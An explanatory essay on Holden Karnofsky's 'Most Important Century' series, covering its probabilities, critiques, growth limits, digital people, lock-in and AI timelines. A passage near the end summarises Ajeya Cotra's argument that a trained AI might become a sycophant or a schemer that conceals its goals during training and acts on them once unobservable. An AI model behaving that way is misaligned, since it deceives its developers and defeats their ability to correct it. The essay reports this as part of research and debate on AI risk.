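# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series

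## What the series claims and why Karnofsky wrote it

In the "Most Important Century" series, a set of blog posts published in 2021, Holden Karnofsky argues that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, because advanced artificial intelligence could speed up science and technology and bring on a deeply unfamiliar future. Karnofsky was then co-CEO of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for global health and development charities backed by good evidence. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*.

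The posts appeared on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. He chose the name because he wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them, as he explains on the blog's *About* page (2021). An outline, *"Most important century" series: roadmap* (2021), is dated 30 June 2021. Karnofsky announced the blog two weeks later in *New blog* (2021). It was meant for readers interested in effective altruism (the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources) who might have no background in it. The main posts came out over that summer, and supplements followed into November.

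Karnofsky begins with humanity's place in the history of the galaxy. He follows this with two posts on copying human minds and one on the limits of economic growth. He then discusses what kind of AI would matter, why it might be hard to control, and, over four posts, when it might arrive. The series ends with two posts on how to respond.

Karnofsky's reason for writing the series came from his job at Open Philanthropy, which was committing money and staff on the basis of a belief that few outsiders had heard of. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that he could not point anyone to a written account of the reasoning, and that it had existed in conversations, on whiteboards and in stray Google Docs, not in a form that "a skeptic could look at and criticize". Open Philanthropy first responded with a research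 programme called worldview investigations, whose staff wrote long technical reports on the questions its giving depended on. The reports were public but dense, and lay readers could not easily see how they fitted together, so Karnofsky wrote the series as an overview. He wanted either more attention for the idea or criticism good enough to change his mind.

Karnofsky makes "few-to-no claims to originality". In the acknowledgements to his summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he credits conversations with Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the general influence of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the worldview investigations team, especially Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Much of the evidence in the series therefore comes from the organisation he helped to run, which he discloses.

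### The thesis and its probabilities

Karnofsky states the thesis in two parts in the roadmap, which opens the collected edition, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*. He sees a good chance of each:

1. During this century people will develop technologies that end the central role of present-day human beings, who will be "no longer the main force in world events". People now have their last chance to influence how the transition goes.
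2. Whatever becomes the main force will create highly stable civilizations that populate the whole galaxy for billions of years. This century's transition could shape all of that.

Karnofsky's candidates for the new main force include digital people (hypothetical people who would exist as software) and misaligned AI (AI that competently pursues goals at odds with human interests). He thinks it is very unclear whether any of this would be good or bad. He argues that many outcomes are possible and that people alive now can affect which one happens.

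The technology he has in mind is transformative AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky defines it as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He concentrates on one kind, AI that could do essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology. The same post contains the three estimates on which the thesis rests:

- a probability of about 2/3 that transformative AI arrives by 2100;
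- given that, at least 1/2 that humans soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events;
- given that too, at least 1/2 that whatever replaces them will be able to create a stable galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years.

Multiplying the first two gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%, for the first part of the thesis. Multiplying by the third gives 1/6, or about 17%, for both parts together. Karnofsky rounds these to "15–30%", where the upper figure is for the claim that humans lose their central place and the lower figure is for the far larger claim about the galaxy. Both products are lower bounds because two of the three inputs are stated as "at least".

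They are also rough, as Karnofsky acknowledges in a Cold Takes supplement on what he means by "most important". He adds that he chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call, and that he would still consider the general idea right if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. The last link also differs slightly from the thesis. In the thesis, the new main force creates a galactic civilization, but the estimate covers only whether it could.

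### "All possible views are wild"

Karnofsky resisted these ideas for years, mainly because they seemed too "wild". It seemed unlikely that we would happen to live at such a special time. In the first full post, "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild", he argues that the alternatives are wild too.

Karnofsky draws a timeline of the galaxy on a linear scale. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. If a civilization from Earth spread through the galaxy at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, it would reach the outer edge in about 1.4 billion years, and he expects the real figure to be much lower. On that scale, the invention of computers, the first space flights and the start of galactic expansion all fall at practically the same point. People alive today would be among the first of a vast number of people, at the start of the brief period in which the galaxy goes from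 nearly lifeless to largely populated.

Karnofsky calls it a "conservative" view to think that civilization will eventually expand across the galaxy, but much later than he expects. Expansion might be 500 years away because AI is much harder to develop than he thinks, or 100,000 years away because civilizations collapse and recover many times. Even a delay of 100,000 years, ten times the age of human civilization, would move the crucial point on his chart by less than a pixel.

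The "skeptical" view is that expansion never happens. Settling other planets might prove impossible, nobody might want to do it, or humanity might destroy itself first. Karnofsky notes that extinction caused by misaligned AI would not count, because the AI could spread through the galaxy in our place. Aliens might get there before us, but they have not done so in nearly 14 billion years and have perhaps 1.5 billion left. Or they might already be here in hiding, leaving the energy of every star we can see unused. He puts the combined probability of the skeptical possibilities above 50%, but he finds it strange to think they are overwhelmingly likely, since that takes great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of everyone who will ever live.

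This rests on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilizations. According to the best analysis Karnofsky knows of, the most likely answer is that intelligent life is extremely rare. If so, our species has already taken the hardest steps towards a galactic civilization. He says signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind, because they would suggest that whatever stopped those species from spreading will stop us too.

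The timeline is hard to fault as a case for a remarkable era, but it does very little to show that this century is remarkable. On it, 500 years and 100,000 years look alike because both fit within one pixel, which has room for a thousand centuries. Karnofsky grants that the conservative view lacks the same urgency for people now alive. He gives less than a 50% chance that galactic expansion ever happens, and about a 17% chance that this century produces something able to carry it out. If ability and achievement more or less go together, at least a third of his probability for a galactic future depends on this century. Nothing in the timeline supports that concentration, so the support has to come from the argument about AI.

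### The hinge-of-history objection

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) builds an argument on the thought that only one of a great many centuries can be the most important. His title comes from Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that we live "during the hinge of history". MacAskill calls a time *influential* in proportion to how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He chose this definition because he wants to know whether altruists who care about the very long run should give now or save. At a 5% real return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now is justified only if there is something special about the present.

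MacAskill's main argument starts from base rates. Before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million. Moving from one in 100 million to even a 10% belief would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million, meaning the evidence would have to be 10 million times likelier if the claim were true than if it were false. He estimates that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance supplies a factor of about 3, and statisticians call 100 "decisive". The case that AI will determine the long-run future rests on informal arguments.

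MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". He thinks a chain of reasoning that puts the reasoner at the centre of history probably contains a mistake, just as a supposedly shuffled deck dealt in perfect order was probably never shuffled. He cites Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to unify the world because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

Karnofsky says this objection is close to his own biggest past hesitation, and he restates it in terms of centuries. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on the definition, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and the starting probability that any one of them is the most important is between 1/100,000 and 1/1,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, as he suggests it may, the probability falls below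 1/10,000,000.

He replies that we know this is not a random century, because we are very early in civilization's history. Civilization is about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and space probes, so it seems reasonable to expect it to launch a galactic civilization within the next 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries. Someone more cautious might say there is a 10% chance of a launch in the next 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. Either way, the chance of a launch in any given century is about 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky admits that this is "still ~100x off" from his own estimate, though the exact gap is 150 to 300 times.

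How much earliness helps depends on the starting probability. Starting from one in 10 million, Karnofsky needs to raise the probability by a factor of 1.5 million to 3 million, and earliness supplies a factor of 10,000, or four of the roughly six orders of magnitude. From 1/100,000, it supplies a factor of 100, about half the orders of magnitude he needs. From 1/1,000, the highest of his starting points, it supplies nothing. In all three cases, the probability must still rise by a factor of 150 to 300.

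The figure of 1/1,000 is at least reasonable, because it follows from MacAskill's own concessions. He regards today's rapid growth as the strongest argument against his view, since growth at anything like this pace cannot last 10,000 years. He says that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should assign at least a 10% chance to our being in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that gives each century a 1/1,000 chance. MacAskill objects that nothing in this argument distinguishes this century from the next several dozen.

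Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, disputes MacAskill's tiny prior probability. MacAskill assumes that the future population will be astronomical, whereas Parfit and others thought our time pivotal because humanity might not survive it. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, and *N* is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/*N* rather than 1 divided by the average of *N*. Small values of *N* dominate that average. A 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last gives 0.1 × 1/7,700, or roughly 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion. The correction supports the first part of Karnofsky's thesis more than the second. Humans could lose their central place whether or not a long future follows, but *N* is enormous if the galaxy is settled for billions of years.

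Karnofsky does not address MacAskill's second argument in his reply. MacAskill argues that people today can do more good than a well-educated European in 1600, who believed in witches and had no idea how long the future might be. Knowledge will presumably keep improving, so later people should be able to do more good than we can. Mogensen answers that this trend cannot settle whether to spend or save. The good people can do by investing may have risen just as fast as the good they can do by spending, and the decision depends only on the difference between the two.

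To get from 1/1,000 to 15–30%, Karnofsky needs a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430. That is a large update to base on forecasts about technology, though far smaller than 10 million. Part of it requires little evidence about AI itself. He cites an Open Philanthropy report that estimates about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, based on almost nothing except how long and how hard people have tried to build it. Multiplying that by his two probabilities of one half gives 10% for the first part of the thesis and 5% for both parts, within a factor of about three of his own figures. But this calculation takes the two halves as given, and MacAskill's doubt applies most strongly to them. Someone can believe in transformative AI this century and still question why it should determine the next billion years, when later upheavals might matter as much. Karnofsky concedes in a supplement that he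 could have done more on lock-in, the state in which a society's rulers or values become fixed for a very long time.

Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would reliably lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they aren't. This objection is fair when someone refuses to consider the evidence at all, but less fair when someone asks for evidence that favors the claim by a few hundred to one.

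The exact probability may matter less to a grantmaker than the dispute suggests. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 first version of his argument, MacAskill found it plausible that altruists should put significant resources into acting on the hinge hypothesis whether they gave it a probability of 30% or 0.1%. Karnofsky's own estimate is 0.1% before he brings in any evidence about AI. He was more hesitant than MacAskill. He told the 80,000 Hours interviewer that a lot of his conclusions might still follow at 0.1%, but then said he was "not really sure" they would.

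## Why growth cannot continue as it is, and what copying minds would change

Karnofsky's case for this century in particular begins with economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, and most people expect this to continue. In *This Can't Go On*, he argues that growth at this rate cannot last even another 10,000 years.

Karnofsky assumes the economy grows 2% a year, which is close to the recent American rate and below the world average. It then doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. To estimate how many atoms are available, he takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, 4.5 trillion Suns, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. That gives at most about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Other large galaxies are too far away to reach in 8,200 years, even at the speed of light.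 Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

The answer hardly depends on the inputs. A thousand times as many atoms would allow only another 350 years of growth.

Karnofsky adapted the argument from *Limits to growth*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson (2009). Hanson assumed faster growth than Karnofsky does, with the economy doubling every 15 years. At that rate it grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years, and each atom in the galaxy would then have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people living as we do now. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes these figures in *The future of growth*.

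### Does matter limit value?

An obvious reply is that growth need not mean more material, since a good film uses no more atoms than a bad one. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan asks Hanson to imagine a universe containing one person and a superb virtual reality machine that makes whatever the person thinks happen in the virtual world. If the person finds that world a good substitute for the real one, Caplan sees no reason to deny that the person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied that virtual experiences may be enjoyable but are unlikely to be that good.

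Karnofsky's own readers raised the same objection, and he responds in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He grants that such growth is conceivable, since someone might discover an experience that the market values at $10⁸⁵, which is 10⁷¹ times everything the world now produces in a year. But he argues that valuing an experience so highly would mean, roughly, that a risk-neutral person would accept almost certain death in exchange for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, they would probably all lose.

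Karnofsky also tries a more generous calculation. Suppose the best second of your life were worth as much as a year of world output, and every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a year of such seconds. He calculates that 2% growth would reach that level in 9,150 years. (He overcounts the seconds in a year by a factor of ten, and correcting this gives about 9,000 years.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better still. He thinks a civilization that understood value well enough to do this would approach the limit quickly, rather than growing at 2% a year for millennia.

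All this assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is valuable, which is not how statisticians measure gross domestic product (GDP). A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *This Can't Go On* points out that if machines could make most goods for almost nothing, GDP would fall while life improved. Measured growth could therefore stop even if value had not reached a limit.

*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) considers the next 100,000 years, during which the speed of light confines humanity to roughly this galaxy. Growth of 2% a year would multiply output by 10⁸⁶⁰ over that period. Even if humanity immediately turned the galaxy's entire mass into people who each produced $1 million a year, the accumulated total would amount to an annual return of 0.08%. If each person produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would still be only 0.3%. Over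 longer periods, the matter within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time, because it lies inside a sphere whose radius expands at most at the speed of light. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, so long-run economic growth can be at most polynomial.

This conclusion requires a ceiling on how much value a given amount of matter can hold. Sandberg and Manheim argue that there must be one, since physical brains have to represent whatever they value and can take only finitely many states. But the ceiling is extremely high. By their estimate, the galaxy could store a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits, while 10⁸⁶⁰ has only 861. They doubt, probably rightly, that any sensible idea of value consists in storing huge numbers. Still, a commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, observed that a limit on the number of possible states does not limit how much anyone values them. Physics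 shows that value is finite, but the claim that 2% growth must end within 10,000 years also rests on a very plausible judgement about minds, that no experience could be good enough to keep up.

### Three ways for growth to end

Karnofsky describes three possible futures given this limit. In *stagnation*, growth slows to a stop, and people are left to argue over how to divide a fixed amount of wealth. In an *explosion*, growth speeds up until the economy reaches the limit. An economy that doubled every year would reach it within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20. In a *collapse*, a catastrophe such as nuclear war or a pandemic destroys civilization or sets it back so far that it never regains today's growth.

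We cannot tell from the limit which of these will happen, or whether it will happen this century. If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, each century would have about a 1.2% chance. Much of that 1.2% would be the chance of gentle stagnation, which would not make the century especially important. Sandberg and Manheim say their argument does not suggest that a turning point is imminent. The commenter on *This Can't Go On* who raised the problem with GDP also complained that predicting the economy will get bigger, get smaller, stay the same or do something else covers "just about every possibility".

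The calculation shows that steady growth is not a safe default assumption. Another few thousand years of 2% growth is at least as hard to believe as an economic explosion, although people often treat it as the more sober forecast. Karnofsky goes further and says an explosion would arguably be "right on trend", because growth has accelerated over the whole of recorded history. He sees a similar pattern in science. In Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries, which starts in 4 million BC, 553 of the 654 pages cover the years after 1500. To turn the economic trend into a forecast, he needs to explain why growth accelerated and why it might do so again.

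### The Duplicator and the feedback loop

Karnofsky argues that copying people could speed up growth because people have ideas. In *The Duplicator*, he borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever walks in. The copies are adults with all the skills and memories of the original, and each costs something to make. Much of the economy today depends on the scarce time of a few people. With a Duplicator, copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could pursue every experiment she has no time for, and other copies could take up physics or computer science.

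The larger effect would be on growth. In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital (such as machines and energy) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital can produce. More people supply more labour and have more ideas, which raise productivity. If the extra output then supports more people, those people increase output further.

Karnofsky illustrates this with food. Two people live on 2 units of food, and each has an idea that doubles production, so output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. That can support eight people, who have eight ideas. Good ideas are now harder to find, so each raises production by only 50%, but output still reaches 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205. If we took the example literally, another round would give more than 10³⁸ units, so it shows only the direction of the effect.

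A simple equation shows when such a loop becomes explosive. Let *Y* be output and suppose that

dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ

where *a* is a positive constant and *b* measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing by *Y* gives the growth rate, aYᵇ.

- If *b* = 0, the growth rate is always *a*, however large the economy gets. Output follows Y = Y₀eᵃᵗ, which is ordinary exponential growth and finite at every date.
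- If *b* is above 0, a larger economy grows faster. The solution is Y = 1/(Y₀⁻ᵇ − abt)¹ᐟᵇ, where Y₀ is output today. The expression in brackets shrinks to zero when t = 1/(abY₀ᵇ), and at that moment output becomes infinite.

Since aY₀ᵇ is today's growth rate, Y becomes infinite in 1/(*b* × that rate) years. With 2% growth and *b* = 1, that is 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and infinitely many such doublings fit into 50 years. This is physically impossible, and Karnofsky reads the infinite result as a sign that growth would become as fast as possible until it ran into a limit.

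The loop stopped working with the demographic transition, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output then made people richer but no longer led to more children. Growth settled at a roughly constant rate, as it does in the equation when *b* is about 0. A Duplicator would let extra output lead to more people again, because a copy is quick to make and needs no upbringing. Karnofsky adds that growth will accelerate only if the extra minds arrive faster than new ideas become harder to find.

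### Does history support an explosion?

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman, then Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to estimates of world output over thousands of years. Extended forward, the curve reaches explosive growth (more than 30% a year) by 2043–2065 and infinite output this century.

Using that curve as a forecast is in tension with Karnofsky's own account. The curve describes an economy in which the loop works, and he says the loop has been broken for generations. Roodman's dates are estimates of how soon an explosion might come if something restored the loop, and they give no independent reason to think that something will.

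The historical record is also in dispute. The early part of any such curve relies on rough reconstruction, because nobody measured world output in 5000 BC. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether economic history shows a smooth acceleration. The main alternative is a series of distinct "growth modes", with a very slow one before farming, a faster one from about 10,000 years ago, and the industrial one of the past 200 years.

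In a supplement on historical growth in the Cold Takes collection, Karnofsky calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration and says he is far from confident. He then argues that viewing history as a sequence of growth modes leads to much the same conclusion. Hanson extrapolated that sequence in a 2000 paper and found that the world could enter a mode within the next century in which the economy doubles every two weeks or faster. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern. The three-mode account has only two transitions, which is very little evidence for predicting the date and speed of a third.

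The theoretical case does not depend on the ancient data. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, examined it in a report on whether advanced AI could drive explosive growth. According to the Cold Takes supplement, he found that most growth models predict explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would be enough. He calls AI that could do this work PASTA, and considers it the most likely way to restart the loop.

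Economists' usual objection is that production needs many things at once, so the task that is hardest to speed up limits the overall speed. In another supplement, Karnofsky names this as the weakest point of the series. AI might automate 99% of what science requires, but progress could still be held up by the last 1%, such as regulatory approval or the results of a slow experiment. If that 1% took up 1% of the time, doing everything else instantly would make science 100 times faster. That gain would be enormous, but it would happen only once and would not produce the ever-faster growth of the equation with *b* above 0.

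Karnofsky replies that the automation could be confined to a small part of the economy. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, because each would help make more of the others. Magnus Vinding, who is sceptical of such shortcuts, argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that a million times as many agents writing better software would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would again have to advance the entire economy. Both therefore think software alone is not enough, but they disagree about whether a small set of industries could be self-sufficient. Karnofsky concedes that he has not spelled out how this would work.

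### Digital people

The Duplicator is imaginary, but Karnofsky thinks digital people, which would have stronger effects, are probably possible. They would be detailed simulations of people, living in virtual environments and able to work in the outside world through the internet or robot bodies. The easiest kind to imagine is a mind upload, a simulation made by scanning a human brain. Neuroscientists are nowhere near understanding the brain well enough for this, and Karnofsky expects it within decades only if AI speeds up research first. He takes many of the details from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* but finds its predictions too specific.

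Like other software, digital people could be copied exactly and run at different speeds, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than humans. A digital person could make hundreds of temporary copies to try different approaches to a problem. Copies that finished could retire to a pleasant life at a slower speed that needs less computing power. In the growth loop, more output would then pay for more computers, which would run more digital people, who would design better computers. In the Cold Takes post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky compares the result with a Duplicator and expects it to be more dramatic. He thinks such a population would soon outnumber biological humans and dominate them politically and militarily, which would fulfil the first part of his thesis.

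They could also experiment on themselves. To find out whether meditation helps, you could have a copy of yourself meditate for several years at high speed and then compare it with yourself. Social scientists could pay New Yorkers to create copies that move to Chicago. These comparisons would be far cleaner than today's trials, which compare people who differ in countless ways. You could also test your own prejudices by having several copies hear the same argument from speakers who appear to differ in race or sex.

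Whoever controlled the virtual environment would decide what its inhabitants experienced. They could eliminate hunger, disease and violence, or they could copy people without their consent, imprison them, force them to work or torture them. Karnofsky therefore treats legal rights for the first digital people as essential. Digital people could also settle space more easily, because they could live anywhere that computers could run.

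### Would they be conscious?

Karnofsky believes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human would be conscious, and he argues for this with a thought experiment about gradual replacement. An engineer replaces one of your neurons with an electronic device that responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did. The rest of your brain works as before, so you behave exactly as before. The engineer then replaces the other neurons one by one, until your brain is entirely electronic. If your experience faded along the way, you might notice and say so, but the set-up rules out any such change in behaviour. Moving the same process onto a computer, with the same inputs and outputs, should make no difference either.

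The main objection is that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. The devices guarantee that you will keep saying your experience is vivid, whether or not it is. If consciousness depends on living tissue, it could fade without changing anything you say, so the absence of complaints would not be evidence that it remained. Karnofsky answers that whatever consciousness is, it must be what causes us to talk about it, and that the cause lies in the brain's patterns of information processing, which a computer could share. A sceptic can reject that premise. Karnofsky expects most philosophers who believe everything is physical to agree with him. He cites a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers held that belief, but the figure does not show what they think about simulations.

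Most of the consequences Karnofsky describes would follow even if digital copies of people were not conscious. The copies could still do the same research, produce the same goods and settle the same planets. They would believe they were conscious and might defend their values as fiercely as we do. Their numbers and speed would still give them control over what happened to biological humans. Karnofsky accepts that the stakes would be lower if the copies' experiences did not matter. They could be much lower for anyone who cares about the far future because of how many lives it might contain, since most of those lives would be digital.

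### Lock-in

Emperors and dictators have often wanted to keep their societies unchanged, and all have failed. In his Cold Takes posts, Karnofsky argues that technology could remove most of the causes of this failure. Digital rulers need not die, a population that never aged might have no new generations to bring new values, and whoever controlled the server could watch everyone, which governments cannot do. A ruler could even program the environment to return to an earlier state whenever a forbidden change occurred, such as a new party gaining power. The same method could protect human rights permanently, though Karnofsky finds such lock-in scary by default.

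Competition between societies is harder to remove. A critic on Hanson's blog argued that rivals would keep attacking one another, which would keep the world changing. Karnofsky suggests three ways this might stop. The first country to automate science might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead within months, the great powers might agree to divide the galaxy between them, or space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack. He adds that even endless competition could have a predictable result, a galaxy full of beings that do little except fight for resources.

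He wrote this defence after the main series, in a supplement where he calls lock-in a weak point. He describes his original discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. He says the spirit of the series survives without lock-in, because humans could still lose their central place this century. That is true of the first part of the thesis, but the second part, about stable civilizations lasting billions of years, mostly depends on lock-in.

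Karnofsky also suggests that if people chose between lock-in, predictable competition and a freely changing world this century, it would be the most important century whichever they chose. This conflicts with his argument that free societies would keep getting new chances to lock themselves in, while a few years under a government that wanted lock-in could make it permanent. If so, lock-in could still happen in any later century after one that ended in freedom.

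## AI that automates science, and when it might arrive

Karnofsky expects digital people only after something else has sped up science. His candidate is AI that would do essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology. In his Cold Takes posts, he calls this PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), whether it is one system or many working together.

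PASTA is a narrower idea than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A group of systems that planned experiments and designed factories would count as PASTA even if they couldn't do other tasks, such as judging a novel. Karnofsky chose the narrower idea partly to avoid what he calls the "unnecessary baggage" of debates about AGI. PASTA also doesn't have to make itself far smarter than people. The growth loop would start again even if AI systems were only as good as humans at producing more such systems.

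### Training an AI scientist

Deep Blue, the chess computer of the 1990s, followed rules that programmers had written, such as how many points a captured queen is worth. AlphaZero, a later program, began with random moves, played a vast number of games against itself and adjusted its internal connections after each result. Karnofsky imagines training PASTA the way AlphaZero was trained. An AI would play a "game" of advancing science, with moves such as reading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of people would score its progress. He calls this wildly impractical and offers it only to illustrate the purpose of training.

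Karnofsky expects the work to be divided among many AIs. Developers would train some to write papers and others to design or criticise manufacturing processes, using the records of people who already do this work. They would also train AIs as judges, one of which might learn to recognise original papers from how often later authors cited them. Developers could use its verdicts to train a second judge that sees only the paper and the earlier literature, and use that judge to train an AI author. Manager AIs would hand out the work. Alternatively, an AI might acquire general skills, such as learning from a textbook, and then study science much as a student does. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build all this as a single project, and thinks it more likely that many commercial products will broaden until together they cover everything.

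Building the judges is the hard part, because an AI can learn by trial and error only what someone or something can score. Citations reflect fashion as well as merit, so an AI author trained to earn them might learn to follow fashion.

Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, develops this worry in a guest post in the series. She compares people training a powerful AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in tests, and three kinds of candidate can pass. Saints want to help, sycophants do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and schemers behave well until they have the job and then follow their own plans. A drug-designing AI might become a schemer in three steps. It first becomes curious about physics, because understanding physics helps it design drugs.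 It then learns enough about the world to realise that people are training it. Finally, it hides its curiosity so that further training won't remove it, and pursues physics openly once nobody can stop it. Optimists reply that AI may have no long-term goals, or that people can reward AIs for exposing one another. Cotra describes her own view as unstable but gives significant weight to the pessimists.

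### The work that is left over

PASTA has to do nearly everything because, as explained in the growth argument, a small remainder of human work could hold back the rest. In his appendix on full automation, Karnofsky writes that AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, and that people might not trust it with jobs it could do. His confidence that AI could get past such obstacles comes partly from many conversations in which he judged how well informed each side was. He concedes that this is less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI can automate.

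The objection also affects the forecasts, because an expert who gives a date for AI that can do "everything" may be picturing AI that can do almost everything. That AI could arrive on the forecast date and change far less than AI that can do everything.

### The forecast

Karnofsky gives transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He found no measure of AI capability that experts would accept, so he could not make the forecast in the obvious way, by plotting past progress and extending the line. Computers played superhuman chess in 1997, long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat. When a new result appeared, his researcher friends would disagree about whether it was huge or minor.

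He therefore looks for measurable causes of progress. In January 2020 there were no overflowing hospitals from which to extrapolate, but COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially, and anyone who followed the case count could see the danger. His three main sources for AI give these probabilities:

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
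| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |

The lowest figures come from Open Philanthropy's report on "semi-informative priors", or starting probabilities based on very little information. It describes a hypothetical person who went into isolation when AI research began. Each year this person hears how long people have been trying, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not yet succeeded.

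The method grew out of the sunrise problem, which is to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. The classic answer is that after *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is m/(n + m + 1). AI research began in 1956, so by 2021 there had been 65 years of failure. The formula then gives 15/81, or 19%, by 2036 and 79/145, or 54%, by 2100. But it also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a problem like this, so the report starts from a lower probability. Its plausible ranges are 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

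The date when AI research began matters less than one might expect, because even if people had been trying to build AI since civilization began 10,000 years ago, the coming decades would still account for a large share of all the research time and computing power ever devoted to it.

To get from these figures to his own, Karnofsky needs much more additional evidence for 2100 than for 2036. Raising the probability of arrival by 2036 from 8% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of only 1.3, so his minimum for that date requires almost no knowledge of AI, while raising the probability by 2100 from 20% to two thirds takes a factor of 8.

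In a study published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was about 2061. They asked a smaller group when all occupations would be fully automatable, which should follow soon afterwards, but the median answer was about 2138. The median date for automating AI research was about 2104, even though AI research is one of the tasks machines were supposed to do by 2061. Karnofsky concludes that the researchers were not thinking very hard. He calls the survey consistent with his forecast but "potentially not very informative", which is fair, since someone could cite the 2138 answer against him. In a larger survey by Grace's group in 2023, the two main dates were earlier, at 2047 and 2116, but still almost 70 years apart.

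### Biological anchors

Karnofsky relies most on Cotra's biological anchors, a method that asks when someone could afford to train an AI as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. The main version has five steps:

1. Estimate the size of the brain. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and the method treats each as equivalent to one parameter, an adjustable number in an AI model. GPT-3, the best-known language model in 2021, had 175 billion parameters, less than a fifth of 1% as many.
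2. Multiply the size by ten, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains.
3. Estimate the cost of training. This rises with the size of the model, the number of attempts it needs and the length of each attempt. A million attempts that last an hour cost 3,600 times as much as a million that last a second.
4. Project how quickly better hardware and software will make computing cheaper.
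5. Project how much AI developers will be able to spend. Cotra lets this grow to $1 trillion and beyond.

Transformative AI becomes likely once the budget covers the cost of training. In 2021, training on attempts that each took days, weeks or months would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars. That is a million times a $1 trillion budget, so the price would have to halve 20 times. This would happen by 2061 if the price halved every two years, or by 2081 if it halved every three. Cotra replaces such single guesses with ranges and combines several versions of the method to get the probabilities in the table.

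Technical reviewers disputed the third step most. An AI that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by repeating that short task, even though writing an essay looks like a long one. If scientific research breaks down in the same way, training would be far cheaper and the projected date much sooner. Karnofsky thinks Cotra was probably too cautious here.

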